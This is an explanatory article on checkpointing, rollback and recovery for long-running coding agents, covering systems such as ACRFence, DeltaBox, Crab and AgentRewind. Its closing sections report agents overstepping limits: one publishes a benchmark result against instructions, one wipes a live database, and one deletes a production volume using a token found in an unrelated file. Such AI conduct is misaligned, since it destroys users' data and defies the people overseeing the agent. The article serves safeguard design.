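ACRFence is a proposed safeguard for agents that return to an earlier checkpoint. It logs each irreversible call and compares later calls with that log. If a new call is equivalent to an earlier one, ACRFence replays the recorded result instead of executing the call. For example, if the agent tries to repeat a $500 transfer to Bob with a different reference number, it receives the result of the first transfer and no second payment occurs.

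If the new call differs in meaning from the earlier one, for example because it pays someone else, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier call. The new call can proceed only on an explicitly created branch, or fork, so a second payment has to be deliberate. The fork doesn't cancel the first payment.

Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets approval to delete one customer's data, restores the agent to the moment before the deletion and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it also kept a list of used approvals. ACRFence would warn the agent about a used approval, but the service should also reject used approvals itself.

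ACRFence uses a language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing, so developers don't have to define equivalence for every tool. But the model can make serious mistakes. Suppose the migration agent pushes a branch, returns to a checkpoint and pushes a corrected version. The two commands can be identical because they name the branch but not its contents. If the model treated them as the same, ACRFence would return the old success message, and the correction would never reach the repository. The model could also mistake a repeated payment for a new one, and a hurried user might then create a fork and pay twice.

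An attacker might also word a request to mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge these risks and haven't built ACRFence or measured its accuracy.

In a stricter approach, from the paper with the laptop example, the harness records which action each call refers to. Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that the calls, actions and approvals alone aren't always enough to decide whether a restore is safe, because the links between them matter too. Their method requires a list of the possible calls and their allowed orders, which is hard to provide for an open-ended coding task. The developer could still give the migration's one database change a fixed identifier. It seems sensible to use exact rules like this for the most dangerous actions and to refer uncertain matches to a person.

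### What changes during a long pause

If the developer pauses the migration on Friday and colleagues change the same handlers before it resumes on Monday, Friday's test results may no longer apply. The harness can compare the shared branch's current commit with the one it saved and, if the two differ, have the agent merge the new work and rerun the tests. Without this step, the agent's push might fail and the agent might then force it, overwriting the colleagues' commits.

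Approvals can become outdated too. If the developer approves a command on Friday and a colleague changes the database on Saturday, the command may have a different effect on Monday. According to Zheng, Song and colleagues, a decision that a checkpoint is safe to restore likewise applies only to the record as it stood at the time. The harness has to check again before acting.

Credentials may also expire during a pause. The harness should tell the agent when this happens, because an agent that is refused without explanation may try to get access another way. The harness should renew an expired credential only if nobody has revoked the agent's access. Some services delete old idempotency keys, so after a long pause a key may no longer prevent a duplicate operation.

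#### Constraints lost in a summary

A harness may resume a long conversation from a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that coding agents build each new summary on the previous one, so repeated summarization can only lose more information. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent deletes ten emails after a summary omits the user's instruction to wait.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in long coding tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarization prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

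In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 19% of users' constraints. The loss was 6% for feature requirements, 36% for instructions about how to work, and 37% for instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from its code, while an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. Language models judged these losses, and a different judge put the overall loss at 24.5%. The study doesn't show that lost rules caused cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

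Other tests found much larger losses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept only 17% of constraints on the benchmark from *Lost in Context Compaction*. Salle and colleagues note that those tests mostly used open-weight models with smaller context windows. Extracting the constraints and storing them separately preserved most of them.

According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Codex restores the initial context after summarization, and another coding agent asks the model to check whether the summary lost anything important. Restoring the initial context may not recover instructions that the user gave later, so copying those from the transcript is safer.

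### Checks before the run continues

The harness should check the approval last, because its validity depends on the earlier checks.

1. Claim the run in shared storage so that only one process can resume it.
2. Load the latest checkpoint and reject it if it is malformed.
3. Look for any stop order or withdrawal of access made during the pause.
4. Copy the user's constraints from the full transcript into the model's next request.
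5. Renew expired credentials without giving the agent more access than before.
6. Compare the repository and other outside systems with their saved state, merge new work and rerun affected tests.
7. Find every call that started but has no recorded result, and check whether it took effect. If the action is still wanted, resend the saved request with its original key, provided that the service still honours the key. Otherwise, ask a person about any outcome that remains uncertain.
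8. Confirm that the approval still covers the exact action under current conditions, and ask again if it doesn't.
9. Mark the approval as used in shared storage, then start the action.

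## Saving and restoring the agent's workspace

A resumed run can continue only from what the harness saved, and many harnesses don't save everything the task depends on. By two in the morning, the migration agent has accumulated a long conversation, edited a few dozen source files, installed some packages and started a test server in the background. A checkpoint might include all of this or only the conversation.

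### What each method saves

The conversation is the easiest layer to save, because the harness already stores it as text. Restoring only the conversation returns the model to an earlier point in the discussion but leaves every file as it is.

Git, the version-control system that most developers use, saves the files that somebody has committed. Developers usually have it ignore installed packages, build output and local settings, so going back to an earlier commit doesn't restore those. Git also doesn't record running programs.

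Anthropic explains that rewinding to a Claude Code checkpoint can undo edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. If the migration agent runs a script that rewrites 20 handlers, rewinding won't restore them. Rewinding also misses most edits by subagents, most changes from outside the session, and files that are links to other files. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes the same reliance on particular editing tools.

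The timing of checkpoints is a bigger limitation for an overnight run. Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each message the user sends, and the developer sent just one message, at ten in the evening. The only restore point is therefore the start of the run, and restoring the code to that point would undo all the direct edits the agent made overnight.

Cursor, another coding agent, also takes snapshots that cover only the agent's changes and stores them locally, separate from Git. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor 3*, it takes one for every prompt that leads to code changes, so it would have the same problem overnight. Both products' documentation tells users to rely on Git for permanent history. The developer could tell the migration agent to commit after each handler, which would give 40 restore points for the source code.

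A filesystem snapshot records everything on a disk volume at one moment, whichever program wrote it, so it includes packages and the output of scripts. A process checkpoint saves a running program's memory and its list of open files, but not the contents of those files. CRIU is the usual Linux tool for process checkpoints.

A machine snapshot saves the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, but may not save its disk. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that Firecracker, a common program for running virtual machines, saves memory and leaves the disk to a separate snapshot. Sandbox products such as E2B and CubeSandbox save both.

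| Method | Conversation | Source files | Packages and other files | Running processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | No | Committed versions | Usually not | No |
| Claude Code checkpoint | Yes | Edits by Claude's editing tools | Only edits by those tools | No |
| Filesystem snapshot | If stored on that volume | Yes | Yes, on that volume | No |
| Process checkpoint | If the agent is one of the saved processes | No | No | Yes |
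| Machine snapshot with disk | If the agent runs inside the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a restore leaves out a layer. They recorded agents completing tasks, replayed the recordings, crashed each replay at a random point and restored it in different ways. For Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 13% of tasks. Also restoring the files raised this to 28%, and restoring the processes as well raised it to 100%.

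On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in open-source projects, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time. Those tasks rarely leave anything running, while Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on a background service. The migration is mostly code editing, but it also uses a test server, so it partly resembles the Terminal-Bench tasks.

A replayed agent can't notice and repair missing state. Wu and colleagues also tested a live model in a smaller trial of 50 Terminal-Bench tasks. Compared with replay, success rose from 6% to 28% after restoring only the conversation, but fell from 48% to 34% after restoring the files as well. They explain that a live agent may notice missing state and try to fix it, which can disturb the environment further.

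### Why files and processes must match

Suppose the migration agent writes a new file of order-handling code at 1:00 and starts the test server, which loads the code into memory. At 1:30, the harness restores the files to their state at 12:50 but leaves the server running. This removes the new file from disk, but the server still answers requests using the code in memory, so the tests pass when the agent runs them. The next time the server restarts, it fails because it can't find the file.

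The opposite mismatch can do more damage. If the harness restores a database program's memory but leaves its newer data files in place, the program may write old cached data over newer records.

The harness can avoid both problems by stopping every process and restarting it from the restored files. This is safe but can be slow, because a new process lacks the data the old one had computed or loaded. Dong and colleagues tested a method that copied the files, restarted the agent's program and repeated its earlier actions. Each restore took 14.2 seconds on average, and copying files accounted for only 4% of that time.

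Saving both layers helps only if the two copies come from the same moment. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for running tool calls to finish, freezes every process in the container, and saves the memory and files before letting the processes continue. If any part of the save fails, Planarian doesn't treat the result as a valid checkpoint.

### Copy-on-write

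Most of the workspace stays the same from one step to the next. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory. Copying everything at each save would therefore mostly duplicate data the system already has.

Copy-on-write avoids this by letting the saved version and the current version share their data. When a program changes a shared block, the system copies that block and changes only the copy. If the migration's workspace holds 10 gigabytes and the next step changes 40 kilobytes, the two versions still share almost all their data. Saving is nearly instant because the system only has to mark the existing data as shared.

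Operating systems use the same method for memory. When a process forks, it creates a child process that starts with the same memory. The system copies the table that lists the memory pages but copies a page only when one of the two processes writes to it.

### How DeltaBox works

DeltaBox, described in a paper for a November 2026 conference, applies copy-on-write to both files and processes. It saves a checkpoint as follows.

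1. The agent finishes an action and sends its next request to the model. No command is half finished, so the files and the process's memory agree.
2. The agent's process forks. DeltaBox freezes the child, which becomes a template containing the memory at that moment.
3. DeltaBox makes the current file layer read-only and places a new, empty layer on top. Later writes go to the new layer, while reads look down through the layers for the most recent version of a file.
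4. DeltaBox registers the file layers and the template together as one checkpoint. If something fails before this point, the incomplete checkpoint never becomes available.

In the background, CRIU writes the memory changes to disk as a backup. A separate program holds the network connection to the model, because a forked process can't safely inherit it. This program also receives any reply that arrives during the save. This all happens while the agent is waiting for the model anyway, and the measured delay to the agent was zero.

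To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the agent's current process, switches back to the saved file layers and adds a new layer for later writes. It then forks the frozen template, and the new process continues from just after the save. The template stays frozen, so DeltaBox can use it again. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, it rebuilds the process from the CRIU copy, which takes an average of 9.29 milliseconds.

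The faster method works only if the agent's process has a single thread and no child processes when DeltaBox saves it. Otherwise, DeltaBox has to use the CRIU copy, as it often would for a coding agent that leaves a test server running.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines.

| System | Average save | Average restore | Total time relative to model and tool time alone |
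|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01–1.02 times |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 1.74–2.04 times |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | 1.64–1.86 times |

The workload was unusually demanding. It came from SWE-Search, a program that treats a bug fix as a tree of possible actions and repeatedly returns to earlier points to try other branches. Each recorded search averaged 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores over 30 rounds, whereas an ordinary overnight run might restore once or never.

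Saving after each of the migration's 1,000 calls would take about 18 minutes at E2B's average speed, or 3.7% of the night. DeltaBox would take about 11 seconds, mostly while the agent was already waiting for the model to respond. Saving in milliseconds therefore helps a single continuous run only modestly, though it matters a great deal for tree search.

DeltaBox also saves less than the virtual-machine systems. It restores processes and the files in the task's repository, but not files elsewhere on the machine or the operating system's state. If the agent installs a package outside the repository, rolling back with DeltaBox won't remove it. The virtual-machine systems take longer partly because they save and restart the whole machine, which some tasks need.

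### Deciding when to save

A harness can save at fixed intervals. For example, Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can save every three turns so that an evaluation can recover from a crash. Docker's coding agent records the working directory in a hidden Git repository at turn boundaries, according to Docker's *Snapshots*. The developer can then undo the agent's changes without affecting the project's own Git history.

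Other harnesses save the workspace before actions that look risky. Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback* explains that the company's Hermes Agent saves before file edits and certain destructive shell commands, such as those that delete or move files. The agent makes at most one checkpoint per directory per turn, so the user can't return to a point between destructive commands in the same turn.

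Like a permission rule, a list of commands misses changes made inside scripts. Only 5.3% of the 12,483 shell commands that Wu and colleagues collected contained the symbols that redirect output, usually to a file.

Their system, Crab, therefore checks what a command changed. Crab sits between the agent and the model, and treats each new request to the model as the end of a step. A monitor in the operating system reports which files and processes have changed since the last save. Depending on what changed, Crab saves nothing, only the files, or both files and processes.

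Crab skipped unneeded saves for 87% of the steps in Claude Code's tasks, and for 70% and 75% of the steps in the other two agents' tasks. Wu and colleagues compared its decisions with hand-made labels for 2,063 steps and found no missed changes. It wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the steps that had none, but each mistake caused only an unnecessary file snapshot, which takes tens of milliseconds.

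Skipping saves matters most when many agents share a server. File snapshots stayed fast under load, but saving process memory became slow because the agents competed for the same disks. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every step made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long. With Crab, task times stayed within 1.9% of those without crashes or checkpoints, even though each task included a crash and recovery. If the model replies before a save finishes, Crab holds the reply until the save is complete.

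When the agent runs outside the sandbox, Crab recovers from a crash by restoring the last checkpoint and running the interrupted command again. This is safe for changes inside the sandbox, because the restore undoes them, but a database change on an outside server could happen twice.

Planarian saves a checkpoint when the user, the harness or the agent requests one between tool calls, rather than at a fixed frequency. It attaches a description of the current state to each checkpoint and later adds notes on what happened next. After a restore, the harness gives the agent this information and keeps the existing conversation, so the agent still has a record of which attempts failed.

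When Guo and colleagues had Planarian save after every tool call, completion time rose by about 1% on system-administration tasks and less than 3% on build-and-configuration tasks. Making a full copy each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. These percentages can't be compared directly with Crab's because the tasks and machines were different.

Crab's automatic saving suits an unattended run better, because an agent that has misunderstood an instruction has no reason to request a checkpoint before acting on it. But Planarian's descriptions would help a developer who has to choose among hundreds of restore points. A harness could use both, with the operating system determining when to save and the agent or another model describing each checkpoint.

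### How often to save

If saving slows the run, the interval between saves has to balance the time spent saving against the work lost in a crash. A classical formula gives the best interval.

Let C be the time one save takes, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving uses a share C/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M, so the share of time lost to failures is T/(2M). The total cost is:

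C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives T = √(2CM)

The formula omits the time needed to restore a checkpoint because that time doesn't depend on the interval between saves. It assumes that a save takes much less time than the interval, and that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures.

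Suppose failures occur every two hours (7,200 seconds) on average. With E2B's 1.07-second save, the best interval is √(2 × 1.07 × 7,200), or about 124 seconds, which is roughly every four calls in the migration. With DeltaBox's 10.83-millisecond save, it is about 12.5 seconds. That is less than half the average time between calls, so DeltaBox might as well save after every call. Saving and lost work together would take up about 1.7% of the night with E2B and 0.2% with DeltaBox. DeltaBox's actual figure would be even lower because its saves overlap with the model's response time.

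### How much history to keep

The formula assumes that a failure is visible as soon as it happens, so the latest checkpoint is always good. This is usually true of a crash. But an agent's mistake often becomes visible only many steps later, and every checkpoint saved in the meantime contains it.

If the migration agent makes a mistake at eleven and the developer finds it at six, the harness needs a checkpoint from before eleven. Without one, the developer may have to go back to the start of the run or repair the damage by hand. Saving every 12.5 seconds instead of every 124 would preserve, on average, less than one extra minute of work from before the mistake.

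Saving more often can make this worse if the harness keeps only a fixed number of checkpoints. For example, the latest 100 checkpoints cover about 3 hours and 25 minutes if saved every 124 seconds, but only about 21 minutes if saved every 12.5 seconds. Covering seven hours would take about 200 checkpoints at the longer interval and 2,000 at the shorter one.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The migration has only one checkpoint, so it would never reach the 100-checkpoint limit.

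A better policy is to keep recent checkpoints close together and older ones further apart. For the migration, the harness could keep a checkpoint for every call in the last hour and one every 15 minutes before that. By six in the morning it would hold about 150 checkpoints instead of 1,000. Rolling back past the mistake at eleven would discard the seven hours of work after it and at most 15 minutes of good work before it. The harness should also keep the starting point and a checkpoint from before each major change.

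When each save stores only what changed since the previous one, a later save may depend on an earlier one. The harness therefore has to merge the changes before it thins the history by deleting saves. DeltaBox checks for these dependencies, but it chooses which checkpoints to delete based on whether the search program could still return to them. That rule suits an automated search, but in an overnight run the developer might want to return to almost any point.

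Keeping saved processes also takes more resources than keeping saved files. When DeltaBox kept a frozen template for every checkpoint, its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. To limit this growth, it can keep fewer templates and rely on the CRIU copies for the other checkpoints, or skip full saves for steps that only read files. Such steps made up 77% of the checkpoints in one of its tests.

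For older restore points, the harness could keep only the files, the conversation, and a list of the commands that started each running process. After restoring the files, it would stop everything and rerun those commands. This would be slower and would lose whatever the processes held in memory, but a test server can usually reload what it needs from disk.

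## When going back to an earlier state helps

Even with good checkpoints, the agent may not be better off returning to one. Suppose the migration agent writes a shared function at 11 p.m. to check whether a customer is logged in, and the function has a bug. By 2 a.m., 15 converted handlers use it, and a test fails. The agent can keep its work and repair the function, return to a checkpoint from just before 11 p.m. and lose three hours of mostly good work, or restart from the original code.

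### Repair, return or restart

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices using the case of an agent installing DataHub, an open-source project with a web front end. The agent's seventh command installed a version of Node (which runs JavaScript programs) that didn't work with the front end's build tool. The installation succeeded, so nothing looked wrong until a check of the front end failed at command 14.

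HerAgent, the setup system that Li and colleagues built, goes back to just before the group of commands that installed Node. It keeps the packages from the first three commands and redoes the rest. Going back only one command would leave the wrong version of Node in place, along with everything the agent had since installed on top of it. Restarting would remove the wrong version, but the agent would have to repeat the correct early steps and might get them wrong.

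HerAgent divides the setup into blocks of related commands, gives each block its own check, and saves a checkpoint only when the check passes. If a block fails, HerAgent first tries a limited number of repairs, accepting one only if the corrected block then runs from the last clean checkpoint. If no repair works, HerAgent uses a language model to identify an earlier block as the likely cause from the logs, and discards everything from that block onwards.

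HerAgent succeeded on 70.4% of one set of installation tasks, compared with 46.3% for an earlier agent. That gain came from the whole system, including its planning and checks, so it doesn't measure how much going back helped. Li and colleagues also cite an older system that took a snapshot after every command, and whose rollback feature improved results by only 3.1%.

### Choosing the return point

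The best state to return to is usually the last one saved before the mistake, since an earlier one discards more good work and a later one keeps the mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates this choice from the quality of the snapshot, because a more complete snapshot makes a restore more accurate but doesn't correct for choosing the wrong state.

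A person, a fixed rule, a separate model or the agent itself can choose which earlier state to return to. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule for agents that fix bugs. It returns a failed run to the agent's last reasoning step before it first tried to edit the project's source code. In 500 recorded runs, that first try came a median of 60% of the way through, after the agent had read code and reproduced the bug. The rule therefore keeps the investigation but discards the attempted repair. A second model then reads the record of the investigation and writes a new repair plan, which the original agent follows.

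The agent then solved 79 (35.4%) of the 223 eligible tasks it had previously failed, and it used 33% to 41% fewer tokens than when it restarted. Earlier return points gave the planning model too little evidence, while later ones meant it had to undo changes the agent had already built on. Some of the 79 tasks might have succeeded on any second attempt, and others may have succeeded because the planning model was stronger than the agent.

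The rule also depends on the agent investigating once and then making one repair. The migration agent edits its first handler within minutes, so the rule would send it back almost to its ten o'clock start.

### How AgentRewind works

AgentRewind, which Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, presented in August, leaves the choice to the agent. It works as follows.

1. Whenever the model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind saves the conversation and the workspace files as a pair.
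2. If the agent submits its work and a checking program rejects it, the harness asks the agent to decide whether to repair the current attempt or go back.
3. An agent that wants to go back calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier points. Each entry summarises what the model wrote there, which tools it called and which files changed.
4. The agent picks a point and writes a short note about the attempt it is abandoning, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
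5. AgentRewind ends the current run and restores the files and the conversation to the chosen point. It takes earlier replies and tool results from its log and doesn't run the earlier commands again.
6. It adds the note to the restored conversation, together with any notes from earlier returns, and the agent continues.

The note matters because, without it, a restored model receives the same text as before. The model ran at its least random setting in these tests, so the same text would tend to produce the same decision.

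### The Astropy case

In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini worked on Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It had to repair the code that reads FITS files, a common format for astronomical images. It then had to generate a catalogue of valid images and six deliberately malformed test files, and leave those six files unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues compared the results of each choice.

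The agent that could only continue repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue generator with the wrong setting. The generator overwrote the six malformed files with valid ones. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent finished with 9 of the 10 requirements met.

Another agent restarted from the original files after each failure, with notes on what had gone wrong. Each restart recovered the six files but also discarded the library repairs. Over 26 restarts, the agent failed in different ways, such as damaging the files again or forgetting a changelog entry. Its last attempt met the first 8 requirements.

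The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the generator, then returned to the point just before it had run the generator. This restored the six files and kept the library repairs. The agent's note described the damage the wrong setting had caused. The agent then ran the generator with the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

This case suits rollback unusually well, because a single command did the damage, the agent knew which one, and valuable work came before it.

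### What AgentRewind achieved

The main test used MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, and a run succeeds only if it meets them all. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
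| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate by 25.6 percentage points over continuing, and restarting with notes raised it by 15.8. The remaining 9.8 points are a better estimate of what a well-chosen checkpoint adds. With GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success between AgentRewind and restarting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. AgentRewind helped little on tasks where the agent's run was short when it continued, and much more on tasks where the run was longer.

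Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of these partial versions did worse than simply continuing, at 62.2%. Without file restoration, the conversation returns to a point before the damage but the damaged files remain, so the agent is wrong about the state of its workspace. Without the note, the agent loses what it learned from the failure and can repeat it. A short note worked much better than keeping the whole old conversation, which preserves that information but also describes files that no longer exist.

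A harness can also keep the files and discard the conversation. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a supervisor program that restarts Codex when it crashes or shows no activity for more than 30 minutes. The new conversation begins with an instruction to work out the current situation from the workspace. This makes sense when the agent's process has failed but its work is sound. It also keeps outdated descriptions of the files out of the new conversation.

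#### How far the results carry over

MettleBench favours rollback in some ways. It was designed to include tasks in which satisfying one requirement can spoil another and ordinary commands destroy information. A language model wrote the requirements, though every task also has a working solution that doesn't use rollback. In 76 of the 82 tasks, the workspace has no Git repository, so an agent that overwrote a file often had no ordinary way to recover it. Developers' projects usually have one, which should reduce rollback's advantage.

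The experiments differ more from overnight work in the feedback the agent received. After each submission, the checking program reported the first requirement that the agent had not met, and the agent could try again until it had failed at the same requirement five times in a row. The migration agent can detect problems only through its own tests. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind depends on outside checks to recognise when a run is stuck. They also set no limit on time or tokens, so the success rates don't account for the time and tokens used by the extra attempts.

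On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers built, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. That is 74 of the 89 tasks instead of 70, a difference that could be due to chance. Restarting with notes succeeded on 70.8% of tasks, which was worse than continuing.

Another test compared continuing with AgentRewind on identical copies of 50 runs that had already failed under the five-rejection rule. Continuing from the failed state rescued 4 runs (8%), while AgentRewind rescued 15 (30%) and failed on the other 35. The identical starting points make the comparison fair, but the sample includes only runs in which continuing had already failed repeatedly.

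AgentRewind also doesn't restore running processes, and if the workspace is a Git repository, it restores the files but not the commit history. So if the migration agent committed after each handler and then went back three hours, the repository would still contain 15 commits that no longer matched the files.

### When a restore repeats the mistake

Wang and colleagues reached a less favourable result in their study of 95 failed multi-agent runs. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the other 4, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

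In ten runs, an error began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. Restoring a team member to the moment before its first wrong answer would not fix this, because it would still have the wrong task.

These findings are compatible with AgentRewind's because Wang and colleagues studied a restore by itself, whereas AgentRewind adds a note about what went wrong. Without the note, AgentRewind had a lower success rate than continuing without a restore. The new plan in PAUSE has a similar purpose to the note.

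The kind of damage differed too. In most of the 95 runs, the agents answered questions, so the error was usually a false belief and there were few files to restore. MettleBench agents change files, and some changes are hard to reverse by hand. They also received a description of the unmet requirement, while in the 95 runs evidence against the false belief was often present but nobody acted on it.

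The figure of 35 is Claude's judgement from the transcripts. Wang and colleagues didn't restore the runs and try again, so the true number could be higher or lower. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it suggests that before going back, the agent or developer should be able to say what the next attempt will do differently.

### When later work depends on the discarded part

AgentRewind restores the whole workspace to an earlier state, so files created after that point are lost along with the mistake. A harness that restores only the faulty part and keeps the rest can leave the two unable to work together.

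*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. Its first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and its second picks a time and sends the invitations. The harness then detects that the first subtask used outdated calendars. It can restore and repeat that subtask, but the new list of times may not include the one already sent in the invitations.

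DART is a recovery system that checks for this problem. Before it accepts a stage of a subtask as a safe place to resume, four conditions must hold:

- The harness can identify exactly which subtask failed.
- The subtask had completed a stage there and produced everything that later work needs from that stage.
- Resuming there would repeat only that subtask.
- The rules for the task allow the harness to undo what the subtask has done since.

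DART also keeps a checkpoint from the start of each subtask. When something fails, it rules out any checkpoint if restoring it would discard output that later, completed work has already used. It then restores the latest remaining checkpoint, or reruns the whole task if there are none left.

In one test, a scheduling agent had used its choice of a first time slot to choose the second and to finalise the schedule. DART's dependency check blocked an attempt to restore the first choice. With the check off, the restore invalidated both later results. A restore built on LangGraph's checkpoints also invalidated them.

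Across 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. An audit found that none of the 35 was unsafe and none of the 12 blocks was a mistake. Yang and colleagues wrote the rules for both DART and the audit, without independent reviewers. Even if the audit was right every time, finding no unsafe restores among 35 is consistent with a true unsafe rate of up to about 8%.

DART also works only for agents with predefined stages, and only for failures that produce a visible signal. Yang and colleagues call a full rerun "always safe", which seems too strong, since a rerun in the calendar example could send everyone a second invitation.

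Few developers would define such stages for an open-ended coding task, but the dependency check is still useful. If the migration harness restored only the file containing the login function, 15 handlers would call a function that no longer existed. Searching the code for uses of the function would reveal this before the restore.

### Which choice fits which mistake

A simple calculation helps to decide between repairing and going back. Let D be the time needed to redo the work that a return would discard, R the time that a repair attempt takes, and p the chance that the repair works. Going back at once costs D. Trying the repair first costs R, plus D if the repair fails, for an expected total of R + (1 − p)D. The repair is worth trying when:

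R < pD

In the login example, D is 180 minutes. A 30-minute repair attempt is worth making if its chance of success is greater than one in six. The formula assumes that a failed repair does no further damage and that going back would work.

Repair is therefore the natural first choice when the agent understands the mistake and can correct it in one place. If the 15 handlers only call the faulty function, fixing the function fixes them all. Each failed repair lowers p and makes another attempt less attractive. If p fell to the 8% that Zhuang and colleagues measured for runs that were already stuck, an attempt would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 14 minutes.

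Returning to a checkpoint is best when the agent has destroyed something it can't rebuild, or has changed so much that it can't find every affected place. It also requires a checkpoint that predates the mistake and contains work worth keeping, as well as new information for the next attempt. The harness should restore the files and the conversation together.

Restarting makes sense when the original plan was wrong, when nobody can tell which checkpoints are sound, or when the run is so short that little would be lost. The new run needs corrected instructions and notes on the failure. If the developer described the new framework wrongly at ten o'clock, every checkpoint from that night contains the mistake.

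The choice also depends on whether the agent has already shared its work. If it pushed some of the converted handlers at midnight and a colleague has built on them, returning to the eleven o'clock state would leave the agent's files inconsistent with the shared repository. In that case, the agent should keep its work and push a correction.

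## Effects outside the workspace that a rollback cannot undo

Against instructions, OpenAI's long-running model published its benchmark result on GitHub by opening a pull request, which is a public proposal to change a project's code. Restoring a checkpoint could not have withdrawn the result. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but it is cited in six successive record entries, which cut the record from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. One of the entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same benchmark. Opus found the pull request, built on its method and credited it.

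Deleting every copy of the pull request would still have left the method in those entries, and Prime Intellect still wouldn't have known how Opus would have done without it. A harness can often remove a record with one command, but undoing the consequences requires knowing who has read or used the record, which a harness usually can't find out. Developers have more control before an effect happens. They can give the agent a disposable copy to work on, make its actions reversible, or hold an action until they are sure they want it. If a harmful effect happens anyway, they have to compensate for it.

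### Disposable copies

A disposable copy lets the agent run real commands on something nobody depends on. Some database services offer branches, which are separate copies made by copy-on-write. For example, an agent that has to split a column of customer names into two can make the change on a branch and test the application against it. If the change is wrong, the developer deletes the branch. The branch responds as a real database would, so the agent can find and fix most errors there.

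This protection fails if the agent can still reach the original. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, recounts a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to a website's live database. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that needs a disposable "shadow" database and wipes it before use, but gave it the live database's address. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so it did not recreate two tables missing from those files. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

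The agent should therefore have a password that works only on the copy. The copy also needs its own credentials for other services. If a test version of an application keeps the live key for an email service, it can send real messages to every customer in the copied table.

### Making effects reversible in advance

With soft deletion, a service hides deleted data and erases it only after a waiting period. If an agent mistakenly deletes a storage volume that is still in use, the developer can restore it during that period. Backups keep a separate copy of the data, and code-hosting services reject force pushes to protected branches.

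These protections fail if the agent finds a route they don't cover, or if one command can delete both the data and its backups. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had both problems in April 2026.

#### What PocketOS lost and recovered

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. According to Crane, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and did so with a single request, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

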